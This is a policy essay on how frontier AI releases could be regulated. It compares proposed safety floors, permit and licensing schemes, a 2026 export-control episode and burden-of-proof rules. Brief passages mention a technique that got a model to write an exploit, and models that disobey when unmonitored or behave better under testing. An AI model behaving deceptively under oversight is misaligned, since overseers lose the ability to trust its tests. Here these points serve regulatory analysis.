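The market leader has less reason to hide its results than the argument suggests. Ash already achieves 1%, so a 1% limit would burden its competitors much more than Ash. It might even exaggerate its result for that reason, which is why the regulator should do the measuring. The temptation to hide results is stronger for a company like Birch, which could keep a better filter in the laboratory and file results only for the one in use. Testing the public product wouldn't reveal the unused filter, so the law would have to require developers to file the results of safety research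 as well, and protect employees who report omissions.

Developers can also hide results more easily when the formula uses only the data the regulator has. The Clean Air Act's averages count only plants for which EPA has emissions information or, in small industries, could reasonably get it. If Ash filed nothing, the limit for new models would double to 2%, and the average for existing ones would rise from 7.2% to 8.75%. Compulsory filing prevents this if every developer has to take the test.

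Because there are only five companies, they could realistically reach an informal understanding not to improve too quickly, and no rule can entirely prevent this. The regulator could weaken such an understanding by letting independent researchers compete to build better filters, and by basing the next limit on their results if developers could use those filters.

### A floor that only rises

The closest proposal for AI is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026. It would apply to companies that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 operations. Each company would file a safety framework covering five dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models acting outside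 human control. In the framework, the company would have to explain why its tests are sufficient and state which results would make it act or stop.

Under ARI's proposal, a federal regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks after the first round of filings, then update them on a fixed cycle. It would draw on what developers have promised and published, technical analysis by CAISI, independent research, and what government examiners have found inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements could work in much the same way, but ARI gives more detail about which sources to use.

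ARI rejects both an industry average and automatic use of the industry's best practice. What companies have shown to be feasible "informs the floor but does not cap it". In the five-developer example, the regulator could choose 1%, or 0.5% if independent research justified it, and wouldn't be bound to 7.2%. This addresses the worry that the whole industry may be unsafe, but it gives officials a great deal of discretion. The blueprint contains no formula like the one in the Clean Air Act, so a timid regulator could choose 4% and say it had considered everything.

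The standards could never fall below a level already set. A company that had promised to stop 99% of attacks couldn't weaken the promise when a competitor released a better model. California lets a company do this if it explains the change. The danger is that the regulator could be unable to undo a mistake, such as requiring a test that turns out to be worthless. ARI would therefore let the regulator relax a technical requirement if better science makes it unnecessary, as long as the public's margin of safety doesn't shrink. That seems right, but it requires measuring the margin, which nobody can yet do for loss of control.

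Government examiners would check whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework meets the federal standard. Accredited private firms might eventually help with the first check, but the government would always make the second judgment itself. This suits a best-in-class system because an examiner who has examined every company is well placed to know what the best one does.

The blueprint contains something close to a permit condition, although a developer wouldn't need approval before each release. If officials and a developer disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI says development or deployment should stop until they settle the matter. Heron's developer might then have to withdraw its model while the two sides argued about whether 4% was good enough. A short deadline for settling disputes would make this condition much more acceptable to companies.

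ARI's blueprint would penalise knowingly false statements but never a truthful disclosure alone, and it would protect a company that corrects its own errors in good faith. These rules make it safer to admit a weakness. They do less for a company that has found a better safeguard, because under the blueprint a developer's stronger measures can lead the government to raise the requirements in the next cycle. The blueprint would be stronger with something like the Clean Air Act's grace period for plants that improve early.

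## Who proposes to make release depend on a permit?

ARI's blueprint would let a developer release a model without anyone's permission. Other groups want to require permission. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made proposals that sound similar but would give officials less power.

### Four permits for one model

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, has written two model laws for Congress. The earlier one, the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), would create a federal agency, led by a presidential appointee, to issue permits.

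According to Mowshowitz's clause-by-clause reading of the bill, a model trained with fewer than 10^24 operations would initially face no restrictions. Above that level, the developer would register its training plan before starting and then test the model every month. If the model scored 80% on any one of a set of benchmarks, the developer would have to stop training and report it. The model would then count as "high-concern", as would any model at or very near the frontier, and the developer would need permits to continue.

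Heron would be high-concern from the start. Its developer would need separate permits for the hardware, for training the model, for possessing the weights and for deploying it. Officials would therefore make their first decisions before training began, long before the July release. The deployment permit would cover a stated group of users, so a company that first sold Heron to hospitals would have to apply again to open it to the public.

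In the training application, the company would state the upper limit it intended for Heron's abilities, explain why that level was safe, and predict how those abilities would develop. It would also need a plan for halting the training and telling officials if the prediction was wrong. The deployment application would include evidence that Heron was "robustly aligned", a plan for shutting it down, and an assessment of dangers such as biological weapons.

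Officials would score each application against criteria that they updated at least once a year, but the bill sets no pass mark. The criteria include the applicant's reputation and its record of forecasting what its models can do. If Heron's developer hadn't expected the skill with pathogens that testers found in May, its application could lose points. Mowshowitz likes many of the criteria but distrusts the scoring. A company could spend heavily on a model without knowing what would get it approved, and officials could turn down an applicant they disliked. He admits that companies look for ways around fixed rules, so those rules have to be stricter to give the same protection.

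The Center for AI Policy's second attempt, *Model Legislation* (2025), would base permits on audits by independent private firms. A new agency would not need to hire enough experts to examine every model, but each permit would be no more reliable than the audit behind it.

### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, wants an independent federal regulator led by commissioners from both parties, like the US Securities and Exchange Commission. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* sets out three licences.

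| Licence | Who needs it | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of models above 10^25 operations | Submit plans for managing risk, including shutdown procedures |
| Compute | Data centres and cloud companies above 10^17 operations a second | Track their hardware and verify who their customers are |
| Application | Developers of products that use a licensed model | Declare each product's purpose and sector |

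ControlAI's compute threshold looks far too low. About a hundred Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, would reach it, since each performs about 10^15 operations a second. A cluster at that limit would need more than three years to perform 10^25 operations, so the licence would cover many universities and companies that couldn't realistically train a frontier model. President Biden's order used a threshold a thousand times higher.

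The application licence could affect even more people, since a firm that built a hospital booking assistant on Heron would need one. ControlAI proposes automatic approval for products substantially similar to ones already licensed, which would help once the first few thousand had been licensed.

ControlAI's proposed test is mainly a list of prohibitions. Developers could not build AI that surpasses humans at general tasks, escapes its environment or improves other AI systems. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, so the last ban, read literally, would outlaw the way leading developers work today, which ControlAI may well intend. ControlAI also wants developers to make a robust safety case, although the printed text, presumably by mistake, forbids a system "unless a robust safety case cannot be made".

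### From notice to approval

Belfield (2024) suggests in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments introduce permits gradually. Developers would first notify the government of planned large training runs. Later they would have to submit a safety case before starting a run, covering expected capabilities, security measures and testing plans. Eventually a regulator would have to approve the run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

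Control over releases would grow in the same way. Companies would first share their own test results, then independent bodies would test the models, and finally the regulator would decide whether each high-risk model was acceptably safe and secure. Belfield doesn't give a numerical threshold for this. If the evidence fell short, the regulator could ask for more tests, further training or stronger safeguards.

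To catch secret training runs, auditors could send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with something else would answer late, so the auditor would learn that it was in use, but not what for. Governments could also stop a company that refused oversight from accumulating the chips it needed. Belfield accepts that all this makes much less sense if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, end developers' dependence on huge data centres.

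The gradual approach lets officials learn to assess safety cases before any product's release depends on their judgment, but it requires governments to stay committed for years. When Belfield wrote, the United States had taken the first step with President Biden's reporting order, which President Trump revoked a few months later.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces it and critiques each provision. The blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. Evaluators would examine Heron's capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk.

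CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release. Heron's developer would make the final decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Khan says this is closer to a well-funded government red team than to a permit requirement. She thinks disclosure combined with later liability is workable for most harms but weakest for catastrophes, because a lawsuit can't reverse harm such as a pandemic.

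In September OpenAI appeared to go further. It asked Congress for mandatory "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. It also wanted companies to give prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. The article doesn't report who would have the power to block deployment.

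Anthropic published a framework eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. Quartz reported that the company wanted the government to have the legal power to block or delay dangerous deployments, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines. The framework would require less than that comparison suggests, because Heron would not need a certificate before release, as an airliner does before it carries passengers.

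Anthropic (2026) proposes rules for developers that have models trained with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish a safety framework, a report on each major release and a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would have access to the unredacted reports and the most capable models, and would publish a review of the latest risk report.

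Among the options in the framework is an agency that could act after any of four violations:

- the developer hasn't published the required documents or had the evaluation done
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator didn't get enough time or access
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's review found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

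The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, Anthropic suggests that legislators could require the agency to go to court for these remedies and forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk. Under the second rule, the agency could do nothing if government scientists broke Heron's safeguards in August, after the evaluator had approved them.

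### If nobody has decided by 12 July

Suppose that Heron's developer has submitted everything on time, but officials haven't finished by the planned release date.

| Proposal | Who could hold Heron back | What happens on 12 July |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | The new agency | Heron waits for its permit |
| ControlAI | The commissioners | Heron waits, and may not even exist if the training licence was late |
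| Belfield, final phase | The regulator | Heron waits for approval |
| Anthropic | The agency or a court, after a violation | Heron goes on sale |
| OpenAI | Only the developer | Heron goes on sale with its evaluation unfinished |

Neither ControlAI nor Belfield gives officials a deadline, and the Center for AI Policy's announcements don't mention one. An agency with no deadline has little reason to hurry. OpenAI proposes a deadline in law, but if CAISI missed it, even because it was short of staff, a developer could release its model without penalty. Khan objects that the rule would constrain developers least when the agency was busiest. She suggests either guaranteeing enough money for the evaluations or giving a late agency a limited extension. An extension of, say, 30 days, with written reasons, would be better than having no deadline or allowing release as soon as one is missed.

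### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, two days after Anthropic published its framework, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use the company's Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality on short notice, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

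The letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and rules on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). So the order rested on a statute, but Congress hadn't written it to control AI releases. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department often sends private letters like this about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. It had never used one to cover every foreigner in the world.

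Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check its findings.

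On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, 18 days after the withdrawal, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick citing his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research.

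This arrangement lacked almost everything that the written proposals for permit systems contain. Anthropic had no published threshold to consult or test to prepare for, and officials had no deadline. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the practice has already spread. Although the executive order of 2 June ruled out licensing, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, and it got permission for a broad launch on 8 July. OpenAI agreed to the limit, but it had just seen officials take a competitor's model off the market.

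The think tank opposes the administration, though it concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects mostly to the secrecy, and Anthropic agrees, having called for transparent legal rules that apply equally to every developer. The episode is probably the best practical argument for a permit law. A government that is frightened enough will stop a model with whatever powers it has. A statute with provisions like the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could at least require the government to give reasons and let a court review them.

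### California's SB 27

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would directly regulate the use of AI models to build their successors, which a release permit does not address. Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on 7 December 2026. It would not require permission for each release.

The bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers can use for recursive self-improvement. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving companies and that the state's Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter. The monthly reports on computing power would be subject to independent verification, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

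Mowshowitz also describes provisions for minimum spending on safety and security, a delay before developers can use a new model for AI research, and potentially limits on how fast or how far capabilities may advance. The delay could have applied to Heron in April, when engineers began using it to write code, if that code was for AI research.

The caps would apply continuously, so a developer wouldn't have to wait for officials to approve each model. If the office missed a quarterly review, the old cap would presumably stay in force. That is a safer default than OpenAI's, although an outdated cap could be too loose or too tight.

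A company that doubles its total computing power can double its research without exceeding a cap on research's share of that power. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon supports other parts of the bill but has doubts about this type of limit. Mowshowitz endorses the bill and expects it to seriously slow progress. He wouldn't have supported such a bill a year earlier, because he feared officials would implement it badly, but he now thinks self-improving AI could be less than a year away.

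### Would permits protect the largest companies?

The Next Web points out that large developers already do everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company might have to create a department to comply. Khan compares audits and mandatory evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the leaders.

Belfield replies that hardly anyone else can join the leading companies. He expected frontier training runs to cost billions of dollars, so paperwork would be a small fraction of that. Mowshowitz answers the same complaint about California's new bills by noting that their main restrictions apply only to the leading companies and would leave them worse off.

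These replies address the cost of applying but not the cost of waiting. A start-up that spends $100 million a month and has no product except its first model would spend $300 million during a three-month wait for a permit, with nothing to sell. Google could keep selling its previous model while it waited. A binding deadline would therefore help new companies more than a discount on the application fee. The Center for AI Policy's scoring system would put new companies at a further disadvantage, because they have no reputation and no record of forecasting.

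### Who would control the regulator?

Companies could also gain influence over the people who issue the permits. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with frontier developers to develop its methods for measuring self-improvement. Khan objects that whoever defines such a benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. She would let companies contribute, but the agency would publish its methods, have independent scientists check them and keep the final say.

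Staffing is harder. Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, senior officials could not own AI shares, have worked at a leading AI company in the previous three years, or lobby for three years after leaving. This should limit regulatory capture, but it would exclude many of the people who understand the models. Mowshowitz worries that the bill is too strict, and Khan thinks a credible evaluator has to hire from the companies. It seems a reasonable compromise to let such people test models but keep them out of decisions about their former employers.

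Politicians can abuse a permit system too. The Center for American Progress describes how the White House could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back a model that competes with a company the president has invested in. The center wants compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. Anthropic's proposal to hold models of equivalent capability to the same standard would also help, since a company could then point to a competitor's permit in court.

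A permit law would also face a constitutional challenge. Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called the 2024 bill "abjectly unconstitutional" because it would restrain expression in advance. Mowshowitz dismissed this as crying wolf, which does little to answer the objection. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that requiring a licence to export encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint, but the court withdrew the opinion before rehearing the case, and the government relaxed the rules. Restrictions on publishing a model's weights look more vulnerable to this argument than restrictions on selling access to a model on a company's own servers.

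### The cost of waiting

Any permit system will delay some harmless models. If Anthropic's account is right, the Fable 5 order deprived customers of a useful product for 18 days over a technique that gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. The government's approval of GPT-5.6 came 12 days after its limited preview.

Waits this short would be tolerable for a model like Heron. But officials were dealing with only two companies at a time and concentrating on cyberattacks, and a full review of biological risk and loss of control would take longer. Belfield thought the burden would be light because companies train frontier models only once or twice a year, but they release models more often than that. By June 2026 Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 as well as Fable 5, and a regulator would have to decide which of these needed a new permit.

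OpenAI suggests clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. The Center for AI Policy's bill includes a form of less than two pages for specialised systems such as self-driving cars and weather forecasting. Mowshowitz would base eligibility for the shortcut on what a system can do rather than what the applicant plans to use it for. That is the better rule, because a general-purpose model used to recommend films can still provide information about pathogens.

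### A register or a voluntary certificate

Governments could require registration without requiring approval. The Center for AI Policy proposes this for its middle tier, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same for large developers. A register shows officials who is training what, costs little and gives them few opportunities for favouritism. With a register, officials would have known about Heron before training began, but they would have needed some other power to delay it in July.

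Dean Ball, who co-wrote the case for regulating companies by their spending, has proposed a voluntary system. Private organisations, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers that applied. Certified companies would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Heron's developer could skip the certificate and release on schedule, but if a customer then used Heron to make a pathogen, victims could sue the company under the ordinary rules.

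This approach avoids making developers wait for approval or giving an official the power to block a release. But the reward is poorly suited to preventing catastrophes. Protection from a trillion-dollar claim is worth little extra to a company that could never pay it, and a reckless company may not bother to apply. People harmed by a certified company's model would also lose a claim they would otherwise have had. Anthropic and OpenAI both oppose at least the broadest trades of this kind. OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors", and Anthropic says that complying with a federal safety regime should not by itself give a company immunity under state law.

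## Who has to prove that a model is safe?

Officials will sometimes read everything a developer has filed and still not know whether its model is safe. For example, Heron's refusals and its filter each work well in tests, but as 12 July approaches, nobody has checked whether a single trick can defeat both.

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into the burden of production, which is the duty to supply evidence, and the burden of persuasion, which is the duty to convince the decision-maker. Whoever bears the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Different parties can bear the two burdens. In most US states, a defendant who claims self-defence has to offer some evidence of it, but the prosecution then has to convince the jury that the claim is false.

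A filing duty gives the developer only the burden of production. Heron's developer must hand over its results, but it can sell Heron even if they don't show whether the model is safe. A permit requirement also gives the developer the burden of persuasion, provided that officials must refuse the permit when they are unsure. If officials had to grant every permit unless they could show that the model was dangerous, the burden of persuasion would stay with the government.

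| Rule | What Heron's developer must supply | If officials can't tell whether Heron is safe |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Evidence, much of it in summary | Heron goes on sale |
| EU Code of Practice | Evidence and a justification of the remaining risk | Heron goes on sale while the AI Office asks for more |
| FRONTIER Act | Evidence, and access for a verifier if the company is very large | Heron goes on sale unless the Secretary of Commerce can justify an emergency order |
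| Belfield's final phase | A safety case | Heron stays off the market |

The EU Code comes closer than SB 53 to shifting the burden of persuasion, because a developer that can't justify the remaining risk may be breaking its duty to assess and reduce it. But the AI Office would have to prove the breach. Belfield would apply the stricter rule to training runs as well.

### Who has to justify an emergency order

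The FRONTIER Act expressly gives the government the burden of persuasion. If a developer contests a provisional order, the Secretary must "bear the burden of demonstrating that adequate evidence supports the order", according to the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives. The Secretary must also give the developer all the information behind the order. This seems fair, because such an order can take a product away from its users without warning.

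The protection is weaker than it sounds. The Secretary can appoint the hearing officer, so someone from the department may judge whether the department has made its case. If the dispute reaches court, the company has to show that the final order was arbitrary or unlawful. While an order is in force, the company can ask the Secretary to lift it, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The bill doesn't specify which side has to prove that the danger has passed.

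Victims who sued a verifier that had wrongly approved a model would have to prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than civil courts normally use.

In the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic had to persuade the government. It had already withdrawn its models when its senior technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Holds Talks With US in Bid to Lift Curbs* (2026). No law specified what the company had to show. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the United States had shown it could stop a model but had no clear answer on what evidence should trigger that.

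Under the rule that Dario Amodei had proposed earlier that month, officials could block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, so a model would stay on sale if its assessment was inconclusive. By October Anthropic had a draft bill that would allow a block only if a model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A threshold like this sets how large the harm must be, but legislators would still have to decide how likely it must be and who has to prove it.

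### Drugs before and after thalidomide

US drug law has tried two versions of the permit rule. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The following year Congress required manufacturers, for the first time, to show that a drug was safe before selling it. But if the FDA, the agency that regulates medicines, did not act within a fixed period, normally 60 days, the application took effect automatically.

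Companies formally had to persuade the agency, but in practice they had to do so only if an official found time to object. According to another FDA history, companies had filed 13,000 applications by 1962, or roughly two every working day.

One application to the FDA was for thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad prescribed for morning sickness. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA reviewer, decided the company's data were incomplete and refused to approve the drug despite heavy pressure (Clarke, *50 Years Ago*). In 1961 reports began to link it to severe birth defects, and thousands of children in Europe were born with missing or shortened limbs.

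Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, could refuse to approve thalidomide because the company hadn't shown it was safe. She didn't have to prove it was dangerous, and at first she couldn't have. This is the strongest historical argument for giving companies the burden of persuasion. But it is one case, and the outcome depended on a stubborn official objecting in time. The law also let companies send unapproved drugs to doctors to try on patients, so some Americans took thalidomide anyway. A limited release of an unapproved AI model would similarly expose some people to its risks.

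In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval for new drugs. The FDA got 180 days to evaluate an application, and a company could not sell a new drug until the agency approved it. Companies also had to prove that their drugs worked.

OpenAI's blueprint resembles the 1938 rule because a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, but it is weaker in that CAISI could never refuse permission.

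### The asbestos ban that failed

Congress took the opposite approach to industrial chemicals. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put the burden of persuasion on EPA, which had to show that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before restricting it. The Act also left EPA with much of the burden of production. GAO's *Chemical Regulation*, a 2013 review by Congress's audit agency, explained that EPA had to show that a chemical posed certain risks before demanding data on it. EPA therefore had little evidence to use when a company didn't test its product.

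Asbestos should have been an easy case, because scientists already knew it caused cancer. EPA started work on a rule in 1979, and a panel it appointed reviewed more than 100 studies. In 1989 EPA issued a staged ban on most uses. It estimated that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on the method of calculation, and would cost $450 million to $800 million. That is about $2 million to $5 million per life.

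The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the ban two years later in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The court held that EPA had to justify its claim of unreasonable risk and that the burden was heavier for a ban than for a milder rule. The Act required the "least burdensome" rule that would adequately protect people. EPA had compared a total ban with no further action, but it hadn't calculated what the options in between would achieve.

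The court told EPA to start with the mildest option and work upwards, whereas EPA's air permits start with the strictest control. The starting point largely determines who has to do the analysis.

The judges had some good objections. EPA had refused to consider the dangers of asbestos substitutes, some of which also caused cancer. It expected banning asbestos pipe to save about three lives, at a cost of $43 million to $76 million each. It also hadn't told the public about one of its main methods until the hearings were over. A more careful agency might have won, so the case doesn't show that the burden of proof made a ban impossible.

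The burden of proof was heavy enough that EPA stopped trying to control existing chemicals under the Act. Rothschild (2024) writes that the Act was long considered a dead letter after the ruling. By 2009 EPA had used the Act to control only five existing chemicals, and GAO was urging Congress to require less evidence from the agency.

In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement, let EPA order tests without first finding a risk, and required an EPA decision before a new chemical could go on sale. EPA must still show unreasonable risk to restrict a chemical already in use. In 2024 it finally banned chrysotile, the last kind of asbestos that US companies imported.

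The FRONTIER Act would place a lighter burden on the government than the old chemicals law did in two ways. Developers would have to file evidence even if officials had not found a risk, and courts would review emergency orders under the "arbitrary and capricious" test, which the Fifth Circuit described as more lenient than the one EPA failed. However, the Secretary would have to show that a catastrophic risk was imminent, which EPA never had to show about asbestos.

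### "No data, no market"

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, came into force in 2007 with the rule "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data, or it can't legally sell it. GAO noted that year that US law generally required EPA to demonstrate unreasonable risk, whereas REACH required companies to ensure that their chemicals had no adverse effects.

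The slogan describes a burden of production, meaning that a company must supply the required information before it can sell its product. A company can register a hazardous chemical and go on selling it, and officials who want to restrict the chemical usually have to show that its risk is unacceptable.

REACH shifts the burden of persuasion only for certain substances of "very high concern", such as some carcinogens. Once officials put a substance on the authorisation list, a company needs permission to keep using it. To get permission, the company must show either that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

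This is a useful approach for AI because it requires only a complete file for most products and applies the harder duty to those that have already given cause for concern. An AI law could bar Heron's developer from selling it until the developer had filed the results of certain required tests. Unlike SB 53, this would prevent a company from profiting by not testing.

### The case for shifting the burden

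*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI bear both burdens. Regulators would choose the categories of risk and the highest acceptable level for each. Developers would have to show that their risks stay below those levels, and a lack of evidence that a model is dangerous would not be enough.

The paper suggests an illustrative limit of one in 100,000 on the risk of a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, and the same limit for widespread loss of control. It doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each model, each company or each year, which makes a large difference. If 20 models a year each carried a risk of one in 100,000, the total risk after ten years would be about one in 500.

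Much of the paper's argument is that companies in other dangerous industries already have to prove that what they build is safe. For example, US reactor designers must show that the expected frequency of core damage is below once in 10,000 years. That is only a good precedent if the reasons for the rule also apply to AI.

Developers know more than officials, but this mainly supports a burden of production. Once a company has handed over everything it knows, its superior knowledge is no longer a reason to rule against it. The argument for a burden of persuasion depends more on control. Heron's developer can test both safeguards together, add another filter or delay the launch, and the public can do none of these. A company may prefer to leave the test undone if doubt counts in its favour, so counting doubt against it gives it a reason to resolve the doubt.

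The company also profits from releasing the model, while strangers would suffer most of the harm if the model helped cause a pandemic, and the company could never pay for all of that harm. This is a good reason not to let the company decide alone whether to release the model, but it leaves out the customers, who also benefit from a safe model and would lose if officials wrongly held it back.

Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, argues that companies' voluntary safety policies reverse the usual burden of proof because they allow development to continue until tests reveal a danger, even though the tests may not cover every danger. He would require affirmative evidence of safety before development begins.

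### A hundred models

Shifting the burden of proof to developers could help when officials can't investigate every model. Suppose developers want to release 100 models, five of which are dangerous. Officials must prove that a model is dangerous to stop its release, and they have time to investigate only 20, chosen at random. On average, those 20 will include one dangerous model, so the other four will be released even if officials make no mistakes.

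Now suppose each developer has to prove that its model is safe, and officials review all 100 cases. They wrongly pass one of the five dangerous models (20%) and wrongly block about five of the 95 safe ones (5%).

| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| Officials investigate 20 at random | 4 | 0 |
| Developers must prove safety; review passes 20% of dangerous models | 1 | About 5 |
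| Developers must prove safety; review passes 80% of dangerous models | 4 | About 5 |

Compared with the spot checks, the better review prevents three dangerous releases but holds back about five safe models. It is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as holding back a safe model. If the review passed half the dangerous models, that threshold would rise to 3.2. If it passed 80%, four dangerous models would go on sale, the same number as under the spot checks, and about five safe ones would still be held back.

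The result also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only one of the 100 were dangerous, the better review would prevent 0.6 dangerous releases on average and still hold back about five safe models. For the review to prevent more harm than it causes, a dangerous release would have to be more than eight times as harmful as a wrongful hold.

The comparison is biased towards the burden shift in two ways. First, officials review 100 models with the burden shift and only 20 without it, so some of the gain comes from doing more work. If they could still review only 20 after the shift, the other 80 would have to wait, and about 76 of those would be safe. Second, officials wouldn't normally pick models at random. With good filings, they could investigate the 20 that looked most worrying. If those included three of the five dangerous models, only two dangerous models would go on sale, and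 a filing duty would have achieved two-thirds of the gain without changing the burden of persuasion.

A regulator should measure its own error rate before it relies on a permit system. Wasil and colleagues suggest a way to do this for deceptive models. Testers would prepare, say, 100 models that behave identically in certain situations, although some have learned to disobey when they detect no monitoring. The developer would have to pick out the deceptive ones using tools that examine the models' internal reasoning. A regulator could test its own reviewers in a similar way by giving them filings for models that an outside team had deliberately made unsafe. If the reviewers approved eight out of ten of these models, the permit system wouldn't be ready.

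### Can anyone prove that a model is safe?

Nobody can prove that a model will never do harm, but regulators don't demand such proof for other products. The FDA approves a medicine that kills a few patients if it helps enough others. A law needs to set an acceptable level of risk and specify how sure officials must be that a product stays within it.

How sure officials must be that a model is safe can matter as much as who has to prove it. In most civil cases, a party wins if its claim is more likely than not to be true. If that standard applied to permits, officials who were 60% sure that Heron was within the limit would have to approve it, despite a 40% chance that it wasn't. Legislators should require much more confidence than that for a model that could help cause a pandemic.

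A more serious objection is that developers lack the methods to prove even this much. Miotti concedes that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". Wasil and colleagues list several kinds of evidence, but in 2024 they found no case in which research into the inner workings of neural networks had meaningfully strengthened an argument that a model was safe. They also found few mathematical guarantees of safety for frontier models. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident from decades of records on pumps and valves. AI developers have no comparable records, and an AI model, unlike a pump, may behave better because it is being tested.

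Miotti answers that companies may have to invent new methods before they proceed. If they couldn't, his rule would in effect ban the models it covered. That position is coherent, but its supporters should defend it as a ban. Officials might also come under pressure to approve something and start accepting weak arguments, which could move the review's error rate towards 80%.

The objection is weaker for some dangers than for others. Experts can attack Heron's safeguards thousands of times and count the successes, so its developer could reasonably bear the burden of persuasion on pathogens. For loss of control, a developer may still be able to show that its model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about its July models mainly for this reason. This argument will fail as models improve. A strict permit rule would require a developer to stop if it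 could show neither limited capability nor reliable control.

A compromise would be to shift the burden of persuasion to the developer only after a warning sign, much as REACH does. Every developer would run required tests and file the results. Most models would then go on sale unless officials objected. But if a test showed that a model could guide a student towards a pathogen, the developer would have to prove that its safeguards were good enough. Heron would have triggered this requirement in May, and the doubt about its filter would have kept it off the market in July. The weakness of this approach is that it relies on the tests to detect the danger.

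### Delay also costs lives

People can die when a permit system delays a useful product. Critics of the 1962 US drug law argued that American patients were dying while they waited for medicines already on sale in Europe. Such deaths are harder to see than the injuries thalidomide caused, so officials may give them too little weight.

Delaying all 95 safe models may do more harm than wrongly holding back five of them. If the review takes a month, the public loses a month's use of each safe model, or nearly eight years of use in total. If each would save 1,000 more lives a year than the model it replaces, the delay would result in about 7,900 more deaths. If each dangerous model carried an expected loss of 1,000 lives a year, as in the earlier example of Heron and a pandemic, keeping three of them off the market would save only 3,000 lives in the first year.

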